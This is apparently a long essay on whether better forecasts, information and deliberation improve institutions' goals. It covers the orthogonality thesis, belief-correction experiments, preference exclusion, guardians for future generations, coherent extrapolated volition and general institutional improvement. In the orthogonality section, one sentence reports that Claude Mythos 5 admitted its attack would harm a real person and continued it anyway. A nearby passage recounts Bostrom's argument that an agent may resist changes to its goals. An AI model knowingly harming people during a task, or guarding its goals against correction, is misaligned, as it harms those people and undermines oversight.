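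People who saw the evidence corrected about 60 or 70 percent of the error in their first estimates. Democrats and Republicans started from different beliefs but revised them in the same way. Afterwards, 35 percent of people in the informed groups wanted to keep imports at their current level, compared with 43 to 45 percent of those who saw no evidence. Hongyi She concludes that the information changed policy choices only by changing beliefs.

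However, the average belief hardly changed. Informed people in the wage groups expected the cut to raise wages by 1.48 percent before they saw the evidence and 1.47 percent afterwards. Perhaps people who had expected a cut to lower wages learned that it would raise them slightly and changed sides, while those who had overestimated the gain still expected some gain. The evidence also left out consumer prices and workers abroad, so the experiment can't show what people would have chosen if they had known everything relevant.

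### Whether intelligence leads to better aims

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

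David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, learning more facts does not by itself produce a new final goal. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any he will feel on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning the rest of his week.

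Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal might still be hard. *Arguing orthogonality published form* goes further and argues that agents with these combinations could physically exist, and that people able to build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. Neither argument includes an estimate of how often knowledge and bad aims occur together in real institutions. Legislators mostly have some sympathy for others and have to justify themselves in public, so learning might improve a legislature's goals quite often.

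Bostrom also argues that a capable agent might avoid such learning, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. By this logic, an upstream legislature determined to build its dams has reason to keep the farmers from addressing it. But he adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. A legislature is therefore more open to persuasion than a machine with a fixed goal.

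Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can object to the thesis itself. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if anyone who understood a moral truth would want to act on it, a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows would be ruled out. Bostrom had replied earlier that an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand moral truths fully.

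The realist's argument is weakest at the step from understanding to motivation. People often do things they admit are wrong. When asked, Claude Mythos 5 usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, and continued the attack anyway. A realist can say that neither these people nor the model fully understood. But if only those who act well count as having understood, the claim that understanding leads to good action is true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect that better forecasts will produce such understanding.

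### What correcting facts does

Experiments can test how often information changes what people want, and many of them concern immigration. Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study, they put the share at 28 percent when it was 12 percent, according to John Sides's summary for Good Authority. If people oppose immigration because they think there are so many immigrants, learning the true figure should soften their views.

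*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) tested this in seven experiments over 11 years. In one of them, people who read the correct figure lowered their estimates by 6 percentage points, and people whose own guesses were explicitly corrected lowered them by 11. Their views on immigration did not consistently change. The 2016 version of the paper reports answers on a scale from 1 (admit many more immigrants) to 5 (admit many fewer). The correct figure appeared to harden views in 2006, from 3.51 to 3.74, but soften them in 2008, from 3.83 to 3.53. Two further experiments in 2010 together showed a difference of 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance.

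Hopkins and colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates may result from people's attitudes to immigrants rather than cause them. If so, this is a problem for the hopeful position, because some of the beliefs people give as reasons are rationalisations, and correcting them would not change the real reasons.

The number of immigrants may also be the wrong fact to correct. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* finds that most experiments of this kind had little effect, with one exception. But Good Authority mentions a study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and learn the language, increased support for immigration. *Immigration is difficult* reports more promising results from explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally. Someone who had assumed any law-abiding person could simply apply might come to favour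 a different policy without changing their values.

Tariffs provide a similar test. *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (Jo et al., 2026) reports a survey of Americans conducted on 11 April 2025, nine days after President Trump announced large tariffs. Some respondents were shown research on the trade war of 2018–2019. Those who read that the earlier tariffs had passed almost fully into import prices raised their inflation forecasts by about half a percentage point, and those who read about job losses became more likely to expect unemployment to rise. Support for the new tariffs hardly changed. Even without seeing the research, 68 percent of Republicans thought the tariffs would raise inflation, so many supporters probably already expected higher prices and backed the policy anyway.

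Evidence can also push people away from the view it supports. In *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026) surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Evidence that imports had lowered prices or increased total employment made people more likely to want limits on imports. Evidence that imports had cost manufacturing jobs had the same effect, but two to three times as large. The shift in response to the favorable evidence came from people who spent little time on it and from Republicans, while Democrats moved away from protectionism. Alfaro and colleagues think any mention of trade reminded people of existing worries about jobs and China.

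Their findings and Hongyi She's conflict less than they seem to. In both, evidence that Chinese imports had hurt American workers made people less willing to accept those imports. The two studies disagree about whether party loyalty distorts what people learn, perhaps because one asked for a precise estimate of the quantity the evidence described and the other asked more generally about policy. Together, the experiments suggest that correcting a belief changes a policy view when the view rests on that belief, and that people often have other reasons for their views. Those reasons need not be final values, since someone whose view doesn't change after learning the number of immigrants may still have a mistaken belief about crime.

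### What discussion does

Longer and more balanced discussion has produced larger changes. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. They read arguments for and against 47 proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys without meeting. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most.

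Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 percent. Democrats' average support for requiring all cars, trucks and buses to produce no carbon emissions fell from 6.9 to 6.1 out of 10. The control group's views on immigration hardly changed. Not every gap narrowed, and Republicans were at least as opposed to a Green New Deal at the end as at the start.

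The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022) reports that participants became more moderate in the short run but eventually returned to their old views, although they became more likely to take part in civil society. An institution that wanted better goals from such meetings might have to hold them regularly or make its decisions soon afterwards.

Reading alone does not seem to explain the shift. Fishkin and colleagues write that people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all in earlier polls that tested parts of the process separately. One of their sources, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside a poll on airport expansion and revenue-sharing around New Haven, Connecticut. One explanation is that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their views to others.

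None of this shows whether people's final values changed. A Republican who no longer wanted to cut refugee admissions might have learned that screening was stricter than he thought, or he might have begun to care more about refugees. The dam in the earlier example is worth 20 to the upstream country and does 300 of damage downstream. A legislator who gives the downstream farmers a weight of 10 percent, but thinks the damage is only 100, scores the dam at 20 − 10 = 10 and supports it. When she learns the true figure, the score becomes 20 − 30 = −10 and she opposes it, with the same values as before.

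Better information can therefore protect people as long as decision-makers give their interests at least a little weight. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask, both before and after the discussion, how large a loss to the farmers would outweigh a given gain at home.

Meeting the people affected by a decision may improve goals more than learning about them does. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls on the Roma in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia, which linked contact during the discussions to support for better treatment of those minorities. Similarly, decision-makers might give more weight to farmers' interests after spending a weekend with some of them than after reading a forecast of hectares lost. However, the evidence is again about support for policies rather than goals, and contact may have changed that support partly by teaching people facts.

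EuroPolis, a Europe-wide poll in 2009, had weaker effects. Luskin and Mohanty report in *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes* that participants became somewhat more open to immigration and slightly more inclined to act on climate change. They also examined whether learning alters how strongly underlying values, such as traditionalism, shape people's views, which is a different question from whether the values change. Smets and Isernia compared participants with a control group and found that beliefs became more nuanced on some issues but not on immigration, and that people's predispositions played a large part.

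AI could make such discussions cheaper to run. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes systems that supply checked facts during a meeting or help participants clarify their views beforehand. It also cites an experiment in which people found an AI mediator's summaries more impartial than those of human mediators. But *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that when people argued about politics with AI, the effect on their attitudes to political opponents depended mainly on which side they had to argue.

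### Whether voters can state their goals separately

Futarchy assumes that a society can change how it combines information and leave the value part alone, as Hanson puts it in Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023).

In principle, people can state goals without knowing what is achievable. They could say how much income they would give up for an extra year of life before any policy offered that exchange. A complete set of such rates would settle every choice, but nobody has one. *Vote on values* accepts that a ballot would have to record how much each value is worth relative to the others, and that there are a great many values, with no convenient common unit. People also need some idea of which exchanges are realistic to know which ones to think about. Residents of a town with clean water may never have asked themselves how much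 pollution they would accept for 500 jobs, and their first answer may change when a factory applies to open there.

Beliefs can also enter the goal unnoticed. A voter who says she values hospitals probably values health. If the welfare measure counts hospital beds, her mistaken belief that beds are the best way to save lives has become part of the goal, and market prices will favor beds even where vaccinations would save more people. Representatives could avoid this by using the markets to estimate how many lives each option would save before they decide what to count.

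The other risk is that markets replace arguments that people learn from. In an ordinary debate over a dam, its supporters have to explain where the water will come from, and someone may ask about the farmers. Market prices of 0.62 with the dam and 0.60 without it don't prompt that question. If discussion changes minds more than bare facts do, futarchy would give people fewer occasions to revise their goals.

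How much this matters depends on how good those debates were. Fishkin and colleagues note that citizens mostly talk politics with people who share their views, and that party discipline gives representatives little opportunity to deliberate. Representatives who no longer had to argue about forecasts might also spend more time on what the measure should count. They could publish market prices for outcomes outside the measure, such as next year's harvest downstream. The immigration experiments suggest that giving people another number would often change little, so representatives would probably need to hear from the farmers as well.

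### Tools that favour the truth

In a 2017 essay, the writer Scott Alexander used the term *asymmetric weapon* for a method that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is asymmetric if better evidence gives a speaker an advantage, whereas shouting is symmetric because anyone can do it. Even a small advantage can add up over many debates. If the true side has a 60 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent debates, it will win a majority of them about 98 percent of the time.

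*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether persuasion favors the truth. In conversations, persuaders were more successful when they argued for true claims than for false ones. When participants received only a hint about the answer, they were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the reverse. The advantage of truth was also smaller with AI persuaders than with human ones. AI was more persuasive overall, so the advantage may shrink further as these systems improve. AI systems may also argue better for positions they are biased toward, in which case the advantage would depend on those biases being correct.

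A voter who sees only a market price can't easily tell whether it is a good forecast, even if it is accurate.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) judges AI models against deliberative polls instead, which is useful where nobody agrees on the right answer. In a randomised experiment with six models, people discussed policy proposals that earlier polls had covered, and the researchers compared their changes of opinion with those in the polls. A model that moved people toward its developer's politics should do badly. But a model could do well without making anyone care about people they had previously ignored, because the polls may have changed only beliefs.

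A tool can also favour the truth without favouring good goals. The upstream legislature's perfect adviser made no false forecasts, and the legislature used it to take the farmers' water. A tool improves goals only if it helps good ends more than bad ones. This is most likely when a bad policy depends on public ignorance, and when the tool shows the policy's effects on outsiders to people who would object and could stop it. Neither a private planning system nor a more complete population register does any of this.

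A rough test is whether an institution with a bad goal would want the tool. The dams' promoters would gladly buy the adviser for their own use. But they might be much less willing to let the adviser publish the farmers' losses and answer questions about them if a few wavering members held the deciding votes.

Even then, the goal may not improve fast enough. In the vector model, where irrigation does net harm and flood defences do good, the legislature gave irrigation three times the weight of flood defences. Extra capacity does good only when that ratio falls below two. If the adviser doubles the legislature's capacity in a year, but legislators take ten years to change their minds, most of the water may be gone before the better goal has any effect. The legislature could reduce this risk by publishing the adviser's forecasts and holding hearings on them for some time before using the adviser's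 plans.

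## Correcting preferences before they are acted on

People may change their minds too late to help those affected by their preferences. A legislature, market or AI system could instead correct the preferences it receives before acting on them. It could ignore some preferences, rule out certain results whatever people prefer, count the interests of those who have no vote, or act on what people would want if they thought harder.

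### Ignoring some preferences

Arguments for ignoring preferences usually start from a problem in utilitarianism, which holds that the best policy produces the greatest total satisfaction. Suppose a majority wants to expel a minority. Each member of the majority would gain 1 unit of satisfaction, and each member of the minority would lose 1,000. The expulsion would then raise the total if the majority were more than 1,000 times as large as the minority.

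The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, thought such cases too fanciful to test a moral theory, since no actual Nazi had desires intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the hatred need not be intense if enough people share it. Giving hostile wishes a tenth of their normal weight would only raise the required ratio to 10,000 haters per victim, so Chang would exclude these wishes entirely.

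The economist John Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). He thought utilitarian duties rest on goodwill toward others, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of malice. He would therefore leave "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the utilitarian total, while still counting a person's other wishes. Bierbrauer gives an example in which such preferences do count. Two Hogwarts pupils, Draco and Harry, share a cake, and Draco gets the bigger piece because the division takes account of his envy of Harry.

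Excluding a preference can change the result of a vote. Suppose a five-member committee upstream is deciding whether to release extra water in summer. The release would help some members' districts and harm others. Two members also resent the farmers downstream and would dislike seeing them prosper.

| Member | Effect on own district | Resentment | Vote as cast | Vote without resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
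| A | +3 | 0 | For | For |
| B | +2 | 0 | For | For |
| C | −4 | 0 | Against | Against |
| D | +1 | −3 | Against | For |
| E | −1 | −2 | Against | Against |

With the votes as cast, the release fails by three votes to two, and the members' scores add up to −4. Without the resentment, D votes for the release, so it passes by three votes to two, and the scores add up to +1.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all preferences about what other people get, not only resentful ones. Chang explains that Dworkin called these *external preferences* and separated them from *personal preferences*, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities. A white applicant who favours a law school that excludes black students has a personal preference if he wants to improve his own chances, and an external one if he despises black people. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes people's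 prospects depend partly on how much others like or respect them, and he called it a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them.

Dworkin's rule also removes sympathy for others. If A's score of +3 came entirely from sympathy for the farmers, the rule would delete it, leaving a tied vote and a total of −2. Ignoring sympathy makes sense when the count already includes everyone affected, because adding one person's concern for others to those others' own welfare counts the same welfare more than once (Ng 1999, *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*). But the committee never counted the farmers' welfare, so it enters the decision only through A's sympathy.

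Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, looks to people's own preferences for reasons to exclude some of them. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes gives others a reason to discount the craving. People might also agree to ignore one another's meddlesome wishes, if each cares more about being left alone than about interfering. Goodin thinks people already launder some of their own preferences, because in public decisions they tend to express their principles and suppress their selfish wishes.

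He proposes a modest extension of the rule that forbids members of parliament to insult one another. The rule would also protect citizens, so that nobody could defend a law in the chamber by disparaging a minority, though members could still vote for the law. He accepts that this would be a polite fiction, but thinks it would protect the minority's self-respect.

The hardest part of exclusion is knowing which preferences to exclude. If resentment no longer counted, D could object instead that the release might flood a village. Even if motives were perfectly known, someone would have to decide which ones count, and Harsanyi admitted that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate. Exclusion also does nothing about indifference. The upstream legislature bears the farmers no ill will but wants the water, so it would still build its dams after every hostile preference had been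 excluded.

### Rights that no total can override

A constraint can work whatever the motives behind a plan. If the farmers had a right to a minimum flow, a court could strike down any plan that breached it, even one with unanimous support upstream. Goodin objects that a state which counts degrading preferences and then blocks their results has already shown disrespect by counting them. But blocking the plan probably matters more than that disrespect to someone whose well is about to run dry.

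Even very small rights can conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) using the *Pareto principle*, the rule that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He deliberately chose a weak definition of liberty, which required only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that concerns them personally, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly.

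Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more (Crooked Timber, *Lewd and Prude*, 2009).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
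| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man decides about his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so society prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society prefers Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer that too. Whichever of the three options society picks, it therefore prefers another.

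The proof does not depend much on Sen's particular idea of liberty. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) found a version of the same conflict for republican freedom, which is roughly the idea that nobody else has the power to interfere with you at will. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently.

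Chang would solve the problem by letting people give up their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, and neither could complain that society had overridden him, because a right matters only when its holder wants to invoke it.

Another answer is to question the agreement. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle treats agreement the same whether or not people share the reasons for it. Prude wants to protect Lewd, while Lewd wants to corrupt Prude, so society has little reason to act on their agreement. Excluding external preferences has a similar effect. If neither man's wishes about the other's reading count, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the conflict disappears.

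Whether the farmers can give up their right to water matters a great deal to them. Some may gain from selling it, which a strict ban would prevent. But poor farmers might sell at a low price after a bad harvest, and they would also be selling water that their grandchildren will need.

### Guardians for those without a vote

Hanson suggests giving outsiders a weight in a measure of welfare. A country could also give them seats in its legislature, so that their interests are represented in the decision itself. If a legislature reserved 10 of its 100 seats for the farmers, a dam they opposed would need 51 of the other 90 votes, or about 57 percent of the upstream members. The reserved seats would protect the farmers in close votes but not against a large upstream majority.

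Unlike the farmers, future people and animals can't choose their own representatives, so someone has to act as their guardian and judge what is good for them. For animals, the guardian would also have to decide how to compare the loss of a fish population with a household's gain in income.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, a guardian for future people, since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 currently requires 55 public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. One of the Act's seven goals is a "globally responsible Wales", which gives people abroad some weight in decisions too. Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). The Commissioner can review how public bodies apply the Act and make recommendations, which the bodies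 must take all reasonable steps to follow.

The best-known test was a proposed 14-mile motorway south of Newport, across the protected habitats of the Gwent Levels. BBC News' *M4 relief road could end up in courts, Labour AM says* reports that the first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, accused the Welsh Government of misinterpreting its own Act. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports that the government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted".

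A former planning inspector who oversaw the public inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest and that the environmental objections were overstated. Price recalls in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that First Minister Mark Drakeford nevertheless cancelled it in June 2019 because he thought it would irreversibly damage the Levels. Ministers had already spent more than £100 million on the project, and its expected cost had risen above £1.6 billion.

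Howe's successor, Derek Walker, says the Act helped to stop the road. It may have, but Drakeford also had reason to cancel the road because of its cost. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reports that Howe and the government still interpreted the Act in fundamentally different ways after the decision.

Other changes have been smaller. In 2018, Howe's office helped the government revise its guidance for judging transport projects, though the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales later said it was being put into practice slowly. In *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, Price credits Walker with making the government look at pollution beyond protected rivers, and describes a seaweed farm that used the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence.

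In March 2026, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) concluded that progress had been mixed and that change across the whole system was proving hard to achieve. Several witnesses complained that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Commissioners had used their strongest power, a formal review, only twice, and accounting rules prevented the office from saving money for more reviews. One academic pointed out that an office with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Some public bodies preferred the existing approach because they feared stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with mere compliance.

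The Commissioner therefore depends largely on persuasion. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that in November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving new AI data centres until the government had issued guidance on them. Those who approve the projects decide whether to pause.

Giving the office more power would make it harder to ignore a more basic objection, which is that the people it represents can't correct or dismiss their guardian. Some people living in Newport in 2070 might have preferred the road and the jobs it could have brought, while others will be glad of the wetlands. A guardian who claims to speak for all of them may just be adding another present-day opinion to the debate. The objection is weaker for interests that almost anyone would share, such as safe drinking water.

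### What people would want on reflection

Idealisation changes the preferences of those who already have a say. Harsanyi distinguished the *manifest* preferences people show in their behaviour from the *true* preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought policy should serve people's true preferences.

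Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would first estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would then act only on wishes that these improved versions of people agreed on. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to hold back from an action than to take it.

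In the river case, such a system might find that most legislators would give the farmers some weight if they lived among them for a year and heard the best arguments on each side. It would then advise against the dams, even though today's legislators want them. If the legislators would still be divided even then, the system would do nothing, which would protect the river if it had not yet been dammed but would leave any existing dam in place.

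The improved legislators might well still disagree. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers theories in which moral facts depend on what idealised advisers prefer, and asks whether such advisers could still rank the options differently. If they could, someone would need a rule for combining their rankings. The college-admissions chatbot raised the same problem, because the choice of voting rule determined which students lost out.

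The result of reflection may also depend on the views a person starts with. A legislator who begins by caring only about citizens might use her extra knowledge and intelligence to make that view more consistent. Harsanyi did not expect reflection to remove every bad preference, and excluded malice even when it was a person's true preference. Someone who meets the farmers and then reads a nationalist philosopher may also end up with different views from someone who reads the philosopher first. And if people return to their old views some time after a deliberative weekend, as they did after the one in Dallas, it is unclear which views a system should treat as their considered ones.

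Idealisation also gives a lot of power to whoever carries it out, because an official who says that people would really want something else is hard to prove wrong. Heath (1988) argues that any attempt to put Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic principles, and that it has disturbing implications for individual liberty. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. An AI system that predicts people's considered wishes and also talks to them every day could make its own predictions come true.

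### A parliament of moral theories

A legislature may have to act before anyone has finished reflecting. In 2009, Bostrom described a method he was developing with Toby Ord for such cases. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote. To stop the largest group from simply getting its way, they bargain as if a lottery would settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

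Suppose the upstream legislature thinks there is a 60 percent chance that only citizens matter and a 40 percent chance that everyone matters equally. It is considering a dam worth 20 upstream that would do 300 of damage downstream, and a canal worth 100 upstream that would do 120 of damage downstream. Without a deal, the delegates would expect each project to have a 60 percent chance of going ahead. The citizens-only delegates would value this at 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 72. The others, who also count the downstream damage, would value it at 0.6 × (−280) + 0.6 × (−20) = −180. If they agree to build the canal and drop the dam, the values are 100 and −20. Both groups prefer the deal, so the farmers avoid the more destructive project.

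The deal depends on the starting probabilities. If the legislature were 90 percent sure that only citizens matter, the citizens-only delegates would expect 0.9 × 120 = 108 without a deal and would refuse to drop the dam. For a deal to happen, at least a sixth of the delegates must side with the farmers. A moral parliament therefore helps a legislature that already has real doubts about its goal, but it does little to create those doubts.

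### The designers' own values

All of these corrections need a designer, who may have flawed values too. Harsanyi decided which motives were antisocial, Welsh ministers choose the guardian of future generations, and Yudkowsky's programmers would have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Laufer and colleagues similarly argue that in optimisation, even listing the available decisions means assuming who is in control without asking whether they should be. An upstream legislature with the power to launder preferences might classify sympathy for the farmers as disloyalty and delete it. A second body could check the first, but someone would have to choose its members and standards too, and so on without end.

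Leaving preferences uncorrected does not avoid this regress, because counting everyone's resentment at full strength is also a moral choice, and so is limiting the vote to citizens. Every procedure depends on somebody's values, so the practical question is how easily people can find and correct its mistakes.

Reviewing the rules regularly would make this easier. If each review has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular mistake, five independent reviews will find it about 83 percent of the time. Hanson's veto, which tests policies against next year's definition of welfare, gives some weight to a revision before it happens. But a later majority could use the same reviews to abolish the farmers' minimum flow. A constitution could reduce that danger by requiring a simple majority to extend protection to a new group and two thirds to withdraw it. This rule would not be neutral either, because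 it assumes that wrongly ignoring people is usually worse than wrongly counting them.

Public rules also let people outside the institution look for mistakes. In the dispute over the Welsh motorway, the Commissioner and the government argued openly about what the Act required, so anyone could judge their reasons. A company that quietly trains an AI system to refuse certain orders also corrects its users' preferences, but the users can't contest a rule they have never seen. Ruan recommends that anyone who measures value first state who is meant to benefit, how gains should be distributed and who may legitimately decide, so that a formula does not hide those choices.

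Seeing a rule is of limited use to people who can't challenge it. The Senedd committee wants the next Welsh Government to consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. Upstream, if only citizens could bring a case, the farmers would need a sympathetic citizen to bring one for them. A treaty court that heard the farmers directly would be better, but the legislature would have to agree to it. It is most likely to agree while its canals still leak, because it can't yet take much more water and would give up little by promising to leave that water in the river.

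## Whether to improve institutions' decisions in general

If the upstream legislature is most likely to sign a river treaty while its canals still leak, reformers who repair the canals first may lose their best chance of getting a treaty. Few reformers face such a clear choice. Most of them work on forecasting methods, voting rules or AI tools that thousands of institutions could use, and they have to decide whether to offer these to every institution or only to some.

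People who try to improve the long-term future disagree about whether to improve institutions' decisions in general. In 2017 Jess Whittlestone wrote that better decisions in important institutions "could improve our ability to solve almost all other problems". Moss, Clayton and Green quote this line in announcing a working group on the subject. A commenter on *Objectives of longtermist policy making* suggested making political institutions better in general, rather than making them care more about the distant future. Others reply that a better-run institution may just do more harm, so reformers should look at its goals before helping it.

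### Neutral help and selective help

*Value-neutral improvement* means raising the quality of institutions' decisions without trying to change their goals or using those goals to choose which institutions to help. The Center for Election Science, for example, campaigns for better voting methods without trying to change what voters want. *Value-oriented improvement* takes goals into account. Reformers can try to change an institution's goals, as Wales did by appointing a Future Generations Commissioner, or they can help only institutions whose goals are already good. Ian David Moss, one of the working group's founders, has pointed out that reformers can also help one team or improve one decision inside an institution whose goals are otherwise poor. Someone could help the upstream health department plan vaccinations without helping the dam builders.

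The working group became the Effective Institutions Project. In *Which Institutions?* (2021), it describes two ways better decisions can improve the world. An institution can adopt more altruistic goals, for instance by taking responsibility for everyone its decisions affect rather than only the most powerful or visible. It can also become more likely to achieve its goals, by forecasting more accurately, considering more options and giving important decisions more attention. The Project warns that the second approach takes goals as given, so it can benefit an institution while harming everyone else. It recommends these techniques only for institutions that meet a minimum standard.

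That standard is hard to apply when an institution doesn't pursue its stated goals. Moss gives the example of a private health insurer that is meant to keep millions of patients well but exploits them to enrich itself. When an institution seriously disregards its mission, the Project suggests treating what it actually pursues as its goal. Better forecasting might only help such an insurer avoid expensive patients.

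The Project's working definition of its field included bringing decisions closer to the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A large majority of the 43 people who gave feedback disliked that part. Their most common worry was that it would make outsiders suspicious, and several thought reformers should serve an institution's own preferences. The worry is reasonable, because a minister may turn away advisers who openly want to change her aims. Neutral help can reach more institutions, but some of them will be institutions that nobody should want to strengthen.

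### Adding up the effects

By the multiplication rule, the effect of improving one institution's decisions is its alignment times its gain in decision quality. Over many institutions, this gives

average effect = average alignment × average gain + covariance of alignment and gain

The covariance between alignment and gain is positive if better-aligned institutions tend to gain more, negative if they tend to gain less, and zero if gains are unrelated to alignment.

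Power matters too. Moss notes that Denmark's government may make better decisions on average than that of the United States, but its decisions matter much less. Suppose that each institution's alignment score also reflects its power, so that a score of −20 means that each unit of gain does 20 units of harm. Suppose also that nine of ten institutions have a score of +1 and the tenth has a score of −20.

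| Gain of the harmful institution (the others gain 1) | Average alignment × average gain | Covariance | Average effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | −11 |
| 0.45 | −1.04 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.02 | 1.42 | 0.40 | +4 |

Helping all ten institutions equally does net harm, even though nine are benign. The net effect is positive only if the harmful institution gains less than 45 percent as much as each of the others.

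Reformers who choose whom to help don't need perfect judgement. If they misjudge each institution 20 percent of the time, they will on average help 80 percent of the good ones, and they will have a 20 percent chance of helping the harmful one. The expected total is 9 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 3.2. They do good on average as long as they are wrong less than about 31 percent of the time. This assumes that the harmful institution can't get the tool elsewhere. Even reformers who choose whom to train can't control who uses a method once they have published it.

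### Whether good institutions gain more

The 2021 essay that proposed the multiplication rule considered several arguments for general improvement and remained sceptical. It accepted that most institutions may be benign, since they exist to benefit someone, few make harming anyone a priority, and many add to economic growth while pursuing their own ends. But the example of the ten institutions shows that a benign majority isn't enough. Helping all ten equally totals −11 when the harmful one scores −20, but would total +4 if it scored −5. Whether helping every institution does good depends on how harmful the worst ones are, so a reformer could study a hundred more ordinary ones and still not know. The essay's examples of harmful activities were factory farming and research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

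Improving institutions' decisions in general would be safer if it also improved their goals, but better information only sometimes does this. A more competent society might also bring indirect benefits. For instance, if companies publish reviews of their failed decisions, others can learn from them. Such benefits are hard to trace, and they depend on how much institutions make public. If the upstream adviser's forecasts are public, the farmers can at least protest or dig wells in time; otherwise, they may not learn about the dams until the river falls.

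Another argument is that well-meaning institutions will adopt new tools first. The essay's author doubted this, having seen harmful institutions that were efficient and quick to adopt new technology, and benign ones that were slow to change. Moss replied that professions have little contact with one another, so tools that anyone could use may in practice spread through their makers' networks. If the makers mean well, most of the early users may too. He thought this was happening with Metaculus, a public forecasting platform.

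He may be right about the early years, but a head start is temporary. Suppose the nine benign institutions adopt a tool at once and the harmful one adopts it five years later. The tool does 9 units of good a year for the first five years, or 45 in total. After that it does 11 units of net harm a year, which cancels the early benefit about nine years after the tool first appeared. A head start is most valuable if something else changes in the meantime, for example if a new law passes or the harmful institution adopts a better goal.

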